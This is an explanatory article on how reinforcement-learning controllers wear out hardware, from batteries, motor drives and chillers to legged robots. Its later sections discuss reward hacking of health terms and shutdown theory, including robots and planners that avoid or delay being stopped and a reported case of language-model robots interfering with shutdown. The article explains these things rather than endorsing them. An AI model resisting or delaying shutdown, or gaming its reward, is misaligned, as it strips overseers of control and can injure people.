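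The policy therefore needs an estimate of the cell's remaining capacity, and onboard estimates are noisy. If a cell loses 20% of its capacity over 1,000 charges, an error of 2 percentage points equals the capacity lost over 100 charges. Yuan and colleagues smooth the estimates before the policy receives them. When they know the statistics of the noise, they use a Kalman filter, which weighs each new reading against a prediction. Otherwise they use a running average that gives recent readings more weight.

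The simulation repeatedly charged a model of a commercial LG cell from 20 to 80% until it had lost a fifth of its capacity. With 2% noise, the learned policy got up to 21.4% more total use from the cell than the standard method, which charges at a constant current and then at a constant voltage. Charging speed was comparable. With 5% noise, the cell still lasted longer than under the standard method. The table of safe voltages applies to only one type of cell, so a manufacturer would have to recalibrate for each new type.

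Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, tested real cells to find fast-charging schedules that make batteries last longer. A machine-learning model used each cell's early cycles to predict its lifespan, so the researchers did not have to run every cell until it wore out. The program then used these predictions to choose which schedules to test next. It tested 48 cells in parallel, according to Stanford's technology listing. In 16 days, the researchers identified schedules that gave long battery life among 224 candidates. Testing every candidate to the end would have taken more than 500 days. They then checked the method's accuracy in further tests. Unlike Yuan and colleagues' policy, the resulting schedule is fixed and does not adjust as the cell ages.

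## Electric motor drives and industrial equipment

A motor drive converts a battery's nearly constant voltage into the voltages a motor needs, which change with its speed and load. In the legged robots described so far, the policy sent targets to drives that engineers had programmed. Researchers have also trained policies to replace the drive's controller. At that level, a bad command can cause damage in a fraction of a millisecond.

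### How a drive controls torque

A drive feeds its motor through an inverter, which usually has three pairs of transistors, one for each of the motor's three terminals. One transistor in each pair connects its terminal to the positive side of the supply and the other to the negative side, which gives 2³ = 8 switching states. Six push current through the motor in different directions, and two apply no voltage. A controller can choose a state directly, or specify an average voltage and leave the switching to a separate circuit or program called a modulator.

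In *Direct Torque Control of Permanent Magnet Synchronous Motor Drives*, Schenke (2026) trained both kinds of controller on a test bench at Paderborn University in Germany. The first kind chooses a new switching state every 50 microseconds.

Engineers divide the motor's current into two parts that turn with the rotor. The q current produces torque, while the d current strengthens or weakens the magnets' field. In the bench motor, whose magnets sit on the surface of the rotor,

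torque = 1.5 × p × ψ × i_q,

where p is the number of pole pairs (4) and ψ the magnets' flux linkage (0.112 volt-seconds). Each amp of q current therefore gives about 0.67 newton-metres. The d current adds no torque in this motor, but it heats the windings just as much.

### How a bad command does harm

Overcurrent is the fastest way to damage the hardware. The bench motor can carry 13 amps continuously, and Schenke assumes that anything above 16 amps immediately damages the motor or the inverter. The inverter can apply about 33 volts, and the windings have an inductance of 1.44 millihenries. With the rotor at rest, the wrong switching state can therefore raise the current from 13 to 16 amps in about 0.14 milliseconds, or three control steps.

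A policy can also overheat the transistors by switching them too often, even when the current stays within its limit. Each switching event wastes some energy as heat. If one event wastes 0.5 millijoules, 4,000 events a second produce 2 watts of heat and 20,000 produce 10 watts. Two policies can deliver the same average torque while switching at very different rates.

Repeated heating and cooling causes slower damage. The chips, solder and wires in an inverter expand by different amounts, so every temperature swing strains the joints between them. The life of these joints follows a power law like the one for gear teeth, with the size of the swing in place of the load. With an exponent of 5, which is typical for power electronics, one swing of 40 °C does as much damage as 32 swings of 20 °C. A policy that alternates between hard and light work can therefore wear out an inverter that would survive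 a steady load with the same average.

Too much d current opposing the magnets' field can permanently weaken them, especially when they are hot. Drives apply some of this current on purpose at high speed, because the spinning magnets induce a voltage that works against the inverter, and weakening the field keeps the current under control. At 700 revolutions a minute, the bench motor induces about 33 volts, slightly more than the 32 volts the inverter can supply on average over a rotation.

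### Current limits in the reward

Many researchers avoid these risks by training in simulation. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (Traue, Book and colleagues, 2019) describes gym-electric-motor, an open-source simulator from Paderborn. The reward measures how closely the motor follows a target, such as a speed or current. If a quantity exceeds its limit, the episode ends with the lowest possible reward.

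Traue and colleagues include the limits because excessive heat can damage a motor, but they do not list temperature among the motor states. They also replace the inverter's rapid switching with an average voltage to save computing time, so a policy trained this way gets no information about switching losses.

Schenke's reward for the real motor has more gradations. The table lists them in order of priority, with γ as the discount factor.

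| Situation | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Current of 16 A or more | −1, and the drive shuts down |
| Current between 13 and 16 A | −0.5(1 − γ) to −(1 − γ), lower for more current |
| d current above 4 A | 0 to −0.5(1 − γ), lower for more d current |
| Torque error above 0.1 N·m | 0 to 0.5(1 − γ), higher for a smaller error |
| Torque error of 0.1 N·m or less | 0.5(1 − γ) to 1 − γ, higher for less current |

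Because of the factor 1 − γ, the rewards from even an endless series of the worst ordinary steps add up to −1 after discounting, the same as the penalty for one shutdown, so the policy can't gain by tripping the drive.

This reward leaves out switching losses and how long the motor stays overloaded. Discounting reduces the influence of slow heating even more here than in the Go1's training. For the controller that sets average voltages, Schenke used a discount factor of about 0.84 and steps of 100 microseconds, so a penalty 2.7 milliseconds in the future has less than 1% of its weight. The 13-amp threshold has to stand in for temperature, which works because the motor can carry that current indefinitely.

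*Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Q Direct Torque Control with Adaptable Switching Frequency* (Haucke-Korber, Schenke and Wallscheid, 2022) describes a related controller whose switching frequency can change. Fewer switching events produce less heat in the inverter.

### What the safeguard blocks

An untrained policy sends almost random commands, and a low reward for overcurrent arrives only after the overcurrent has happened. Schenke therefore placed a safeguard between the policy and the inverter. For the version that chooses switching states, it works as follows:

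1. A program keeps fitting a simple linear model to the latest measurements. The model predicts the next current from the present current and voltage, and needs no data about the motor in advance.
2. The safeguard uses this model to predict the result of each of the eight switching states.
3. It blocks any state that would take the current above 13 amps. It also blocks states that lead to a current the inverter would not have enough voltage to hold steady.
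4. If it has blocked the policy's choice, the policy's highest-rated remaining state takes over, or a random one during exploration. If no safe state remains, the safeguard applies the one with the lowest predicted current.

The version that sets average voltages has too many options to check one by one, so its safeguard calculates the safe voltage closest to the one the policy outputs.

The reward penalises blocked commands so that the policy learns to avoid them. The training data must therefore pair the penalty with the blocked command. If they paired it with the safe replacement, the policy would learn to avoid the replacement instead.

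### Results on the test bench

Schenke and Oliver Wallscheid had tested deep Q-learning for torque control in simulation in 2021. Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate the future reward of each switching state. For the bench experiments, Schenke first fed the safeguard random commands, then trained ten policies of each version on the real motor for ten minutes each. The current sometimes slightly exceeded 13 amps because the predictions were imperfect, but it never exceeded 16 amps, and no emergency shutdown was necessary.

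The 3-amp gap between the two limits was important because the largest error in predicting one part of the current was 2.5 amps in the tests with random switching. The version with average voltages had a largest error of 1.8 amps and a typical error of about 0.04. Schenke warns that the model may adapt too slowly for motors whose magnetic properties change quickly with current.

The experiment had no bench run without the safeguard, so it cannot show how many violations the safeguard prevented. The safeguard intervened often early in training and much less later, but the commands it blocked would not necessarily have broken anything.

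Simulations give a rough idea of how easily learned drive controllers can break limits. In a search for good training settings, 233 of 500 policies that chose switching states (47%) and 1,843 of 7,553 that set average voltages (24%) violated the motor's limits in the final test. The search included many poor settings, so a well-tuned policy should do better. Schenke doesn't say whether a safeguard was active in these simulations.

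The trained policies followed torque commands quickly. After a sudden change in the target, torque took about 5 milliseconds to respond when the policy controlled the switches directly and 2.2 milliseconds when it set average voltages. But the policies used a lot of negative d current at low speeds, where this motor does not need it. If a motor needs 6 amps of q current, another 6 amps of d current doubles the heat in its windings without adding torque.

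The reward was supposed to discourage this waste, but it favours low current only when the torque error is 0.1 newton-metres or less. Vibrations in the shaft may have kept the error above that threshold too often for the policies to learn to save current. Schenke also suggests that ten minutes of training may have been too short, or that the extra current helped the motor react faster. If the vibrations were the cause, other reward terms meant to protect hardware could have the same problem, because a term that takes effect only when the task is going almost perfectly may have little influence on what the policy learns.

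### Chillers that start too often

Learned policies in industrial plants usually work at a higher level than those in motor drives. They select which machines run and how hard, and conventional controllers carry out the commands. Each command is less likely to cause damage, but a policy can still wear out equipment by switching it on and off too often.

A chiller is a large refrigeration machine that cools water for a building's air conditioning. Starting its compressor typically draws a surge of current that heats the motor, and the bearings may be poorly lubricated at first. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy that DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane tested in two real facilities. Every five minutes, the policy could adjust temperatures and other settings and turn equipment on or off.

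The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use, so it penalized starting a chiller only for the extra electricity the start consumed. A policy that alternated a chiller between on and off at every opportunity would start it 144 times a day, and preventing this requires a safeguard outside the reward.

Luo and colleagues' program treated the plant's operating limits as constraints. At each step, it generated 100,000 possible commands and used a group of neural networks to predict each one's effect on energy use and 24 other quantities. It discarded any command for which a prediction, plus a margin for uncertainty, broke a limit. It then usually chose the remaining command with the lowest predicted energy use, again allowing for uncertainty. The building's own control system could still change a command that failed its safety checks.

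The researchers had considered penalties instead, but found it very hard to get people to put specific values on violations. The same problem would arise for compressor starts. Suppose a €50,000 overhaul is due after 20,000 starts. Each start then costs €2.50, the price of about 17 kilowatt-hours of electricity at 15 cents each, so switching a chiller off and on again to save 10 kilowatt-hours would lose money. The wear per start on a real compressor is much less certain than in this example.

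The policy used about 9% less energy than Trane's existing controllers at a university and 13% less at a building with shops, restaurants and apartments. These figures do not account for wear on the equipment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the evidence comes from two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

The experiments would also have made extra wear hard to detect. The researchers alternated daily between the policy and the existing controller so that both faced similar weather. This is a good way to compare energy use, because each day has its own electricity reading. But both controllers ran the same machines, so if a compressor had failed a year later, nobody could have told which controller had worn it out.

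A designer can penalise switching in the reward. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) does this for chillers on a university campus in Australia. Its reward includes weighted penalties that discourage frequent switching and favour running fewer chillers. The policy also receives a large negative reward until it meets a series of hard constraints, such as balancing the plant's energy flows. Electricity use has the lowest priority.

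### Extra movement in wind turbines

A wind turbine's yaw mechanism turns the rotor to face the wind. Following every change in wind direction would wear the mechanism's motors, gears and brakes. By a common approximation, power is proportional to the cube of the cosine of the misalignment angle, so a turbine loses about 1% of its power when it is 5 degrees off and 4.5% when it is 10 degrees off. A policy that ignores small misalignments can therefore avoid a lot of movement while losing little power.

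*An Improved Yaw Control Algorithm for Wind Turbines via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds this trade-off into a two-part reward. One part penalises the square of the misalignment, weighted by the cube of the wind speed, and the other limits use of the yaw mechanism. The weighting encourages the policy to move the turbine mainly in strong winds, when misalignment loses the most power.

Turning an upwind turbine in a wind farm slightly away from the wind can steer its turbulent wake past the turbines behind it. The farm may then produce more power, but turning the turbine can put uneven loads on its blades.

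*WFCRL* (2025), a set of simulated wind farms for testing such policies, protects the yaw mechanism and the blades separately. To protect the yaw mechanism, it limits how long each turbine can spend yawing and rejects commands that would exceed the limit. To protect the blades, it reduces the policy's reward as the loads on them increase. One of its simulators cannot supply those loads directly, so it uses a proxy based on turbulence and differences in wind speed across the rotor. A policy could reduce this proxy without reducing fatigue by the same amount.

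### No published case of damage

There appears to be no published case of a learned controller damaging an industrial motor drive, a chiller or a wind turbine. The closest evidence is blocked commands on the Paderborn bench and limit violations in simulation. Researchers working on walking robots, by contrast, have described broken gears and overheated motors in their own papers.

Part of the explanation may be that learned controllers have had few chances to damage industrial equipment. Schenke's literature review found that researchers had tested most learned drive controllers only in simulation. Controllers on real equipment also usually work within older protective systems. For example, an overcurrent trip can stop a drive before it breaks, and the operator may record a brief stoppage rather than a fault in the learned controller.

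Damage could also happen without becoming public. A company has little reason to publicize a compressor failure, especially if it sells the controller, and a repair under a service contract may leave no public record. Slow wear is hard to attribute to software. Frequent starts, poor lubrication, a manufacturing defect or a change of use could each contribute to a bearing failing after eight years instead of twelve.

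The absence of damage reports is weak evidence that learned controllers are safe for equipment, but it isn't evidence of hidden failures. Operators could make it easier to tell whether the controllers damage equipment by publishing figures for compressor starts, yaw movement and protective trips, which many plants already record, alongside energy savings.

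## When protecting the machine becomes a competing goal

Most remedies for wear reward a policy for sparing its machine. This reward competes with the reward for doing the job, because a machine wears least when it does nothing. Weighting it too heavily can therefore keep a robot from working, and designing it badly can let the policy earn more reward without protecting the hardware. Some theorists also worry that a machine built to protect itself would resist shutdown.

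### Standing still

Almost any penalty on effort is small when a robot stands still. Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalised the power that each joint loses to heat and friction. By their formula, a joint exerting 1 newton-metre of torque loses about 0.21 watts when still and 0.47 watts when turning at 5 radians per second. Their penalties on foot slip and jerky commands fall to zero when the robot stops moving.

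The task reward should outweigh the penalties a robot avoids by standing still. It usually does once the robot walks well, but it may not early in training. Under Rudin and colleagues' reward for ANYmal, a robot told to walk at 1 metre per second earns 1 point per time step for matching that speed and 0.02 for standing still. A clumsy first attempt that reaches 0.3 metres per second earns 0.14. If stumbling adds more than 0.12 points in penalties, the robot scores lower than it would by standing still. Because the algorithm improves a policy through small changes, it can settle on standing even though good walking would earn far more.

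*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that policies trained from scratch also tend to halt before stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling, and that a speed-matching reward of this form never corrects this. A common remedy is to reward progress towards a goal, but this robot had no running estimate of its position, so its designers added a bonus for speed instead.

Atanassov, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping*, found that a robot being trained to jump can learn to just stand instead, which keeps its energy and acceleration penalties low. They started many simulated robots at random heights with random upward speeds. This let the algorithm discover the rewards for being in the air before the robot had learned to jump.

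Penalties can prevent learning without protecting the hardware. *MoDem-V2* (2023), a paper on teaching robots to handle objects using camera images, tested torque penalties in simulation with weights spanning three orders of magnitude. Torque still spiked when the robot began to practise, because a penalty can only discourage torque that the algorithm has already tried. On the hardest task, turning an object in the hand, the penalty kept the robot from learning at all.

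Torque limits can have a similar effect. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) describes earlier experiments in which simulated characters failed to walk when their torque limits were below a threshold, and suggests starting with generous limits and tightening them during training.

Robots can still learn to walk under a heavy penalty. *LoComposition* (2026) trained four-legged robots with a range of penalty weights on mechanical power, and every policy learned to walk. Heavier weights reduced the energy used per metre but made the policies less likely to spend energy on difficult terrain. The researchers chose the heaviest weight that preserved most of the climbing ability and phased it in during training, which may have helped. The A1 that walked cautiously even when its motors were cool shows the same trade-off with a temperature term.

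Discounting can also make a policy delay its task. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), the robot received its main reward at the end of an episode for reaching a target, and received penalties for torque, joint acceleration and collisions on the way. Walking incurred larger penalties than standing, but with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 200 steps away keeps only 13% of its weight. The policy therefore learned to wait until the last moment and then run. The penalties were meant to make the motion gentler, but running probably loads the joints more than a steady walk. The designers added a penalty for waiting to prevent this.

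### Health terms met in form only

Roboticists say a policy is reward hacking when it raises its reward without achieving the reward's purpose. Health terms can be hacked because they nearly always measure a proxy for wear. For example, some of the battery policies earned a better reward while ageing the batteries faster.

The thermal model that Ségas and colleagues fitted to the Go2 predicts lower temperatures at higher speeds, which could give a policy another way to exploit the reward. They based the reward on the commanded speed "to prevent reward hacking". If the reward used the measured speed, a policy could reduce its penalty by moving without a command.

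The fitted formula predicts that a front-leg motor that produces 12 watts of heat and loses it only to the air in a 30 °C room would settle at about 97 °C on a standing robot and 93 °C on one creeping forward at 5 centimetres per second. The lower temperature adds about 0.02 points to the thermal reward, while a speed-matching reward like Rudin and colleagues' deducts only 0.01 for a speed error that small. Ségas and colleagues fitted the formula to robots that stood still or walked at 0.4 metres per second or more, so it may overestimate the effect of creeping.

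Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid that drifted forward whenever it was supposed to stand still. The speed-matching reward still gave 85% of its maximum at a drift of 0.2 metres per second. Near the maximum, the lost reward grows with the square of the speed, so at low speeds it is outweighed by any benefit that grows in direct proportion to speed, such as slightly easier balance. A penalty proportional to speed, applied only when the robot should stand, reduced the drift to between 1 and 4 centimetres per second.

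Energy terms that divide one quantity by another can be especially easy to game. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, a guide for users of a robot-training framework, gives this example:

reward = forward speed / (joint power + 0.01).

A robot that walks at 1 metre per second on 100 watts scores 0.01. If it falls forward at 0.5 metres per second with its joints locked, the joints do no work and it scores 50. At the suggested weight of 0.1, each step of the fall earns five times the reward for matching the target speed perfectly. The guide doesn't report this behaviour, and a fall soon ends the episode, but a designer who added this term to protect the motors could end up rewarding falls.

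A policy can also move load to a part that no reward term covers. Bora copied settings from a different robot and removed the penalty on waist rotation. On rough ground, the humanoid's waist then turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there for every step. The average reward was 27.4, compared with 25.7 for a corrected policy, and the robot fell in 2.8% of cases instead of 5.3%. An engineer who looked only at the training log would have chosen the policy with the jammed waist. The simulation did not measure wear, but a real motor that keeps pushing against its stop could overheat.

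According to Bora, a joint with no reward term of its own goes wherever the rest of the reward pushes it. Suppose the policy gains 0.1 points for each radian the waist turns. Without a penalty, the waist turns until it reaches the stop. A penalty of μ times the squared angle would balance the gain at an angle of 0.1/(2μ). With μ at 0.5, the waist settles at 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. If μ is below 0.064, the balance point lies beyond the stop, so the waist stays jammed despite the penalty. In the final version, Bora gave the waist a commanded angle and rewarded the policy for following it.

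Müller and colleagues protected Olaf's joints with a barrier like the one on temperature. A joint may move toward its stop at a speed, in radians per second, of at most 20 times its distance in radians from a point 0.1 radians before the stop. At 0.05 radians from that point, for example, it may move at up to 1 radian per second.

Averages can hide a failure of this kind. Bora's humanoid was supposed to practise lifting one leg, and the training program made the exercise harder whenever the average error across ten joints and the whole movement was below 0.25 radians. The robot kept both feet on the ground, and the hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59 degrees (about 1 radian). But the average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians, so the program kept raising the difficulty. A torque penalty summed over all joints can hide a problem at a single joint in the same way.

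### The arithmetic of endings

Simple arithmetic shows when heavy penalties make falling over worthwhile. If a robot receives the same amount c at every step, the discounted total is

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ).

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a constant reward of c per step adds up to 100c if the episode never ends. Suppose the penalties exceed the task reward by 0.1 points at every step. Staying upright is then worth −10, while falling immediately is worth 0 because it ends the episode. The robot therefore scores higher by falling, even though the penalties were meant to protect its hardware.

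A survival term changes the comparison:

| Task reward minus penalties, per step | Survival term | Value of staying upright | Value of falling at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | None | −10 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |

Many designers add a survival term to the reward. *HuMBLE* (2026), which describes a method for teaching robots from human motion, explains that the term discourages behaviour that ends an episode early and helps keep the total reward positive. The bicycle robot in *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026) has a "keep-alive" reward alongside penalties on torques and joint speeds that could stress its motors. Olaf's 20 points per step would be worth 2,000 at a discount factor of 0.99.

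The size of the survival term matters. Reda and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker with terms of 0, 1 and 5, with ten runs for each, and compared the results using a score that left the term out. A value of 1 worked best by a wide margin. With no survival term, the walker tended to fall forward, and with a term of 5 it balanced without ever taking a step.

Too large a survival term can make standing still worth more than stepping. Suppose stepping earns 1 extra point but carries a 0.5% chance of falling at each step, while standing is safe. With a survival term of 1, standing is worth 100 and stepping about 134. With a term of 5, standing is worth 500 and stepping about 401, because each fall forfeits much more reward. Standing is also easy to discover when a policy sets joint angles instead of torques, as most legged robots' policies do, because a single fixed set of angles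 can hold the robot up.

A survival term adds the same reward at every step, so it affects only choices that change how long the episode lasts. It does not protect the motors directly, because it cannot change the ranking of two gaits that both keep the robot upright for the whole episode.

Another remedy is to clip negative total rewards to zero at each step, as *SoloParkour* does. This is the default setting in LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*. But clipping can favour short bursts of high torque. Suppose the robot earns 0.3 for its task at each of two steps and loses 0.2 at each for torque, for a total of 0.2. If it instead uses twice the torque in the first step and none in the second, the squared-torque penalty in the first step rises to 0.8. Clipping raises that step's reward from −0.5 to zero, and the second step still earns 0.3. The burst therefore earns more than steady torque,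 although with a fatigue exponent of 9 it does 256 times as much damage. Without clipping, the burst would earn −0.2 and the policy would avoid it.

Atanassov and colleagues avoid negative totals by multiplication instead. They multiply the task reward by an exponential that shrinks as the penalties grow:

total = task reward × exp(−penalties).

In the two-step example, the gentler, even effort now earns 0.49 and the burst 0.43. A robot that earns no task reward also gains nothing by saving energy. Combined with staged training, this reward produced a policy with which a real Go1 jumped 90 centimetres forward.

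Rudin and colleagues stop any episode that reaches 20 seconds, but the policy has no clock and cannot predict this. If the program treated a time-out like a fall, a robot walking perfectly would seem to lose all its future reward at random. The program therefore adds the critic's estimate of the reward the robot would have gone on to receive. This correction raised the total reward by about 10 to 20%. It also leaves the policy no reason to avoid a time-out, which could be useful if a person needs to stop the robot.

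### Theories of shutdown

Switching off a robot ends its rewards, just as a fall does. If the robot would have earned 0.5 points per step for another 100 steps, it loses 50 points. A system that could foresee the switch-off and prevent it would score higher by doing so.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep itself running, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. A chess-playing robot, for example, cannot win games while unplugged. On this view, self-preservation follows from having a goal, foreseeing the shutdown and being able to act to prevent it, even if the system's objective has no term for survival.

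When a robot is sitting safely on the floor, its health terms usually favour shutdown. A torque penalty is zero when the motors have no power, and an overheated motor cools fastest when it is off. Health terms favour staying on when losing power would cause damage, such as when the robot is halfway up a staircase.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how a learning system reacts to repeated interruptions in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside, which is more important. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and takes it indoors. Suppose carrying earns 1 point, sorting earns 0.6, and rain interrupts half the trips. Carrying then earns 0.5 on average, so the robot may learn to stay inside, even though nobody meant the interruptions to discourage outdoor work.

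Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour rather than as part of the task. Some learning algorithms already do this. Q-learning updates its estimate for an action using the best action available at the next step, whatever the robot actually does there. If a person forces the robot to do something else, the estimate still reflects the reward the robot could have received. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the next action actually taken, so forced actions affect its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning can be safely interrupted in this sense, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safe too. Most of the walking robots described here learn with PPO, which also trains on the actions actually taken, so the proof for Q-learning does not cover them.

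*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In its model, a robot is considering an action but does not know how much the human values that action. The robot can act, switch itself off, or let the human decide. The human knows the action's value and can allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose an inspection robot with a hot motor is at the foot of a staircase. There is a 60% chance that its owner needs today's reading badly enough to risk the motor, in which case climbing is worth 10. Otherwise it is worth −8.

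- If the robot climbs without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it lets the owner decide, the owner allows the climb only when it is worthwhile, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving the choice to its owner, because the owner's decision gives it information it lacks. If the robot already knew that climbing was worth 10, it would gain nothing by asking.

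Human error weakens this argument. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 9.2e, which is less than 2.8 once e exceeds about 35%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing a fully rational human never disables its switch. If the human is only partly rational, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences will disable the switch. The staircase example shows that uncertainty may not be enough to prevent this.

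An ordinary reward function has fixed weights, so a policy trained on it behaves as though 0.00002 points per squared newton-metre were exactly what the owner wanted. If such a policy leaves its switch alone, the reason must be something other than uncertainty about what the owner wants, which is the reason in this game.

### A walking policy and its switch

A typical walking policy has no way to resist being switched off. None of the Go1 policy's 48 inputs describes a switch or a person reaching for one. Its outputs are twelve joint targets, and cutting the power stops the motors whatever those targets are. If no training episode includes a switch-off, training also cannot reward the policy for avoiding one. A survival term in the reward makes such a policy better at staying upright, but does not enable it to prevent a shutdown.

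The policy may still resist someone who tries to stop the robot by hand. Rudin and colleagues push their simulated robots every ten seconds, changing their speed by up to 1 metre per second, to teach them a more stable stance. A policy trained this way would respond to a technician pressing the robot to the floor as it does to any other push, by trying to recover. This resistance would come from training for balance, without any representation of shutdown. That is a good reason for an emergency stop to cut the power directly instead of going through the policy.

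A policy can also learn to avoid an automatic cut-off. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes training a policy for Atalante, a walking exoskeleton for patients. A training episode ends if the exoskeleton uses too much power, partly to prevent overheating. The policy can avoid this cut-off only by moving in ways that use less power, as the designers intend.

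Compensating for weak motors can cause more trouble. A controller may reduce a hot motor's torque to protect it. If the robot also has a network like Sagar and Senanayake's TeAR, which increases commands to a motor that responds weakly, the network may partly undo that protection. This conflict can arise although neither the controller nor the network has a goal of keeping the robot on.

### A planner that can affect the switch

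A planner works at a higher level and might choose a robot's route, decide when to charge, relay stop requests or set temperature limits. If it can predict when people will stop the robot, Omohundro's argument begins to apply.

A planner can avoid interruptions without disabling anything. If technicians in a workshop often stop the robot to inspect it, a planner that learns from completed jobs may start routing the robot around the workshop, much as the warehouse robot learned to stay indoors. Someone reading the log could mistake this for a sensible preference for quiet corridors.

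A health term can give the planner a better reason to delay a stop. Suppose it subtracts 100 points for a damaging fall, and cutting power on a staircase carries a 30% risk of one. Stopping at once then loses 30 points on average, so the planner would have the robot walk to the next landing first. The owner might well approve, but if the technician pressed stop because a colleague's hand was caught in the robot's leg, those extra steps could cause a serious injury. The planner would still choose them, because its calculation includes the danger to the robot but not what the technician knows about the hand.

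In recent tests, some robots run by language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

One possible safeguard is to treat a stop during training like a time-out. If the robot was earning 0.5 points per step when a person stopped it, the program would add the critic's estimate of the future reward it missed, about 50 points. If that estimate is accurate, being stopped doesn't lower the planner's expected total reward. If the estimate is too high, the planner can score more by provoking stops, and if it is too low, by avoiding them. Even a perfect estimate only makes the planner indifferent to stops, so it gains no reward from breaking the stop button or from reporting a broken one.

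### Self-protection as part of the job

Some researchers see self-protection as a foundation for useful behaviour instead of a rival to it. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin model an animal that tries to keep internal quantities, such as temperature and energy, near their set points. If D is the distance from the set points, the reward for a step is

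r = D before − D after.

If a robot's battery has a set point of 80% charge, charging it from 50 to 70% earns the robot 20 points. Charging from 80 to 90% loses 10, so the robot has no reason to collect energy indefinitely. It also cannot gain points by creating a problem and then solving it. If a motor's set point is 50 °C, heating it to 70 °C loses 20 points, and letting it cool again later earns back at most 20.

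Added up over time, these rewards come to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …),

where D₀ is the distance at the start. Maximising the reward is therefore the same as keeping the later distances small. The total can never exceed D₀, which limits what the robot can gain by staying on. A robot that starts at its set points has nothing to gain, and one that starts 30 points away can gain at most 30. A survival term, by contrast, keeps paying for as long as the robot runs.

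A robot rewarded only for keeping quantities such as battery charge and motor temperature near their set points would do best to sit on its charger. The designer therefore has to add the owner's work as another quantity to regulate, such as the number of uninspected rooms, and decide how many degrees of motor temperature one room is worth. Ordinary rewards have the same weighting problem. If the program keeps penalizing distance from the set points while the robot is off, a robot with a low battery can also score better by preventing shutdown until it has charged.

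In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019) argue that machines with vulnerable bodies, which have to regulate their own condition, could develop more adaptable behaviour. The experiments on walking robots support only a much narrower claim, that terms for the machine's condition can keep it working longer. They do not show that self-protection makes a robot more generally capable.

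In Isaac Asimov's fiction, the third law of robotics requires a robot to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with protecting or obeying humans. *Beyond Asimov* (Murphy and Woods, 2009) revises the laws for robots that work alongside people. Its first law makes people responsible for deploying robots safely, and its second requires robots to respond to people according to their roles. The third gives a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it hands over control smoothly and does not violate the first two laws.

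For the robot with the hot motor, this would mean walking to a landing, lowering its body and telling the operator why it has stopped. Refusing to stop and suddenly collapsing would both fail the test. The revision addresses part of Omohundro's concern, because self-protection now includes making it easier for a person to take over. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning will follow this design principle only if the training or the surrounding software makes it do so.

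### Cost, limit or report

A designer can treat the machine's condition as something to weigh against the task, as a limit on what the robot may do, or as information to give a person. These choices differ mainly in who decides when the task is worth the wear.

When training includes a penalty for stressing the hardware, the designer decides in advance how much that penalty weighs against the task. Olaf's policy levels the head when the neck motor gets hot, even if the puppeteer wants him to keep looking up. Unless the software also displays the temperature, the puppeteer sees only that the head no longer follows the command. The weight was probably right for a show, but it might be wrong for a rescue robot, whose operator would sacrifice a motor to reach someone.

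A limit is easier to understand than a penalty, and a policy is less able to exchange it for more reward elsewhere. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* argues that capping a quantity in simulation does not help to enforce a hard constraint on the real machine, but ending the episode does. This is probably because a policy can exceed a simulated cap without being penalized, while ending the episode early trains it to stay away from the limit. Chane-Sane and colleagues take away only part of the future reward, which has the same effect more gradually.

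Limits still have to leave room for emergencies. Atalante's designers had to allow large deviations from its normal posture so that it could recover from strong pushes, while discouraging it from staying in those positions. Similarly, a limit on motor power should let an exoskeleton overload its motors briefly to prevent a fall, because injuring a patient is much worse than damaging a motor.

A robot that reports a problem leaves the decision to someone who may know more. In the staircase example, asking the owner raised the expected value from 2.8 to 6, so asking was worthwhile if the delay or interruption reduced that value by no more than 3.2. If the robot had been 99% sure that the climb was worthwhile, asking would have added only 0.08. If a robot reported every small rise in temperature, its owner would soon learn to ignore the messages.

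Reporting a problem to an operator helps only when the damage develops slowly. A Go2 motor that gains 10 watts more heat than it loses takes about seven minutes to warm by 10 °C, so a warning at 76 °C would usually leave the operator enough time to choose between finishing the job and finding a safe place to stop. Battery ageing leaves weeks or months to respond. But a hard landing loads the gears for about a hundredth of a second, and the wrong switching state can damage a motor drive even faster, so preventing such damage requires limits or a policy trained to avoid it.

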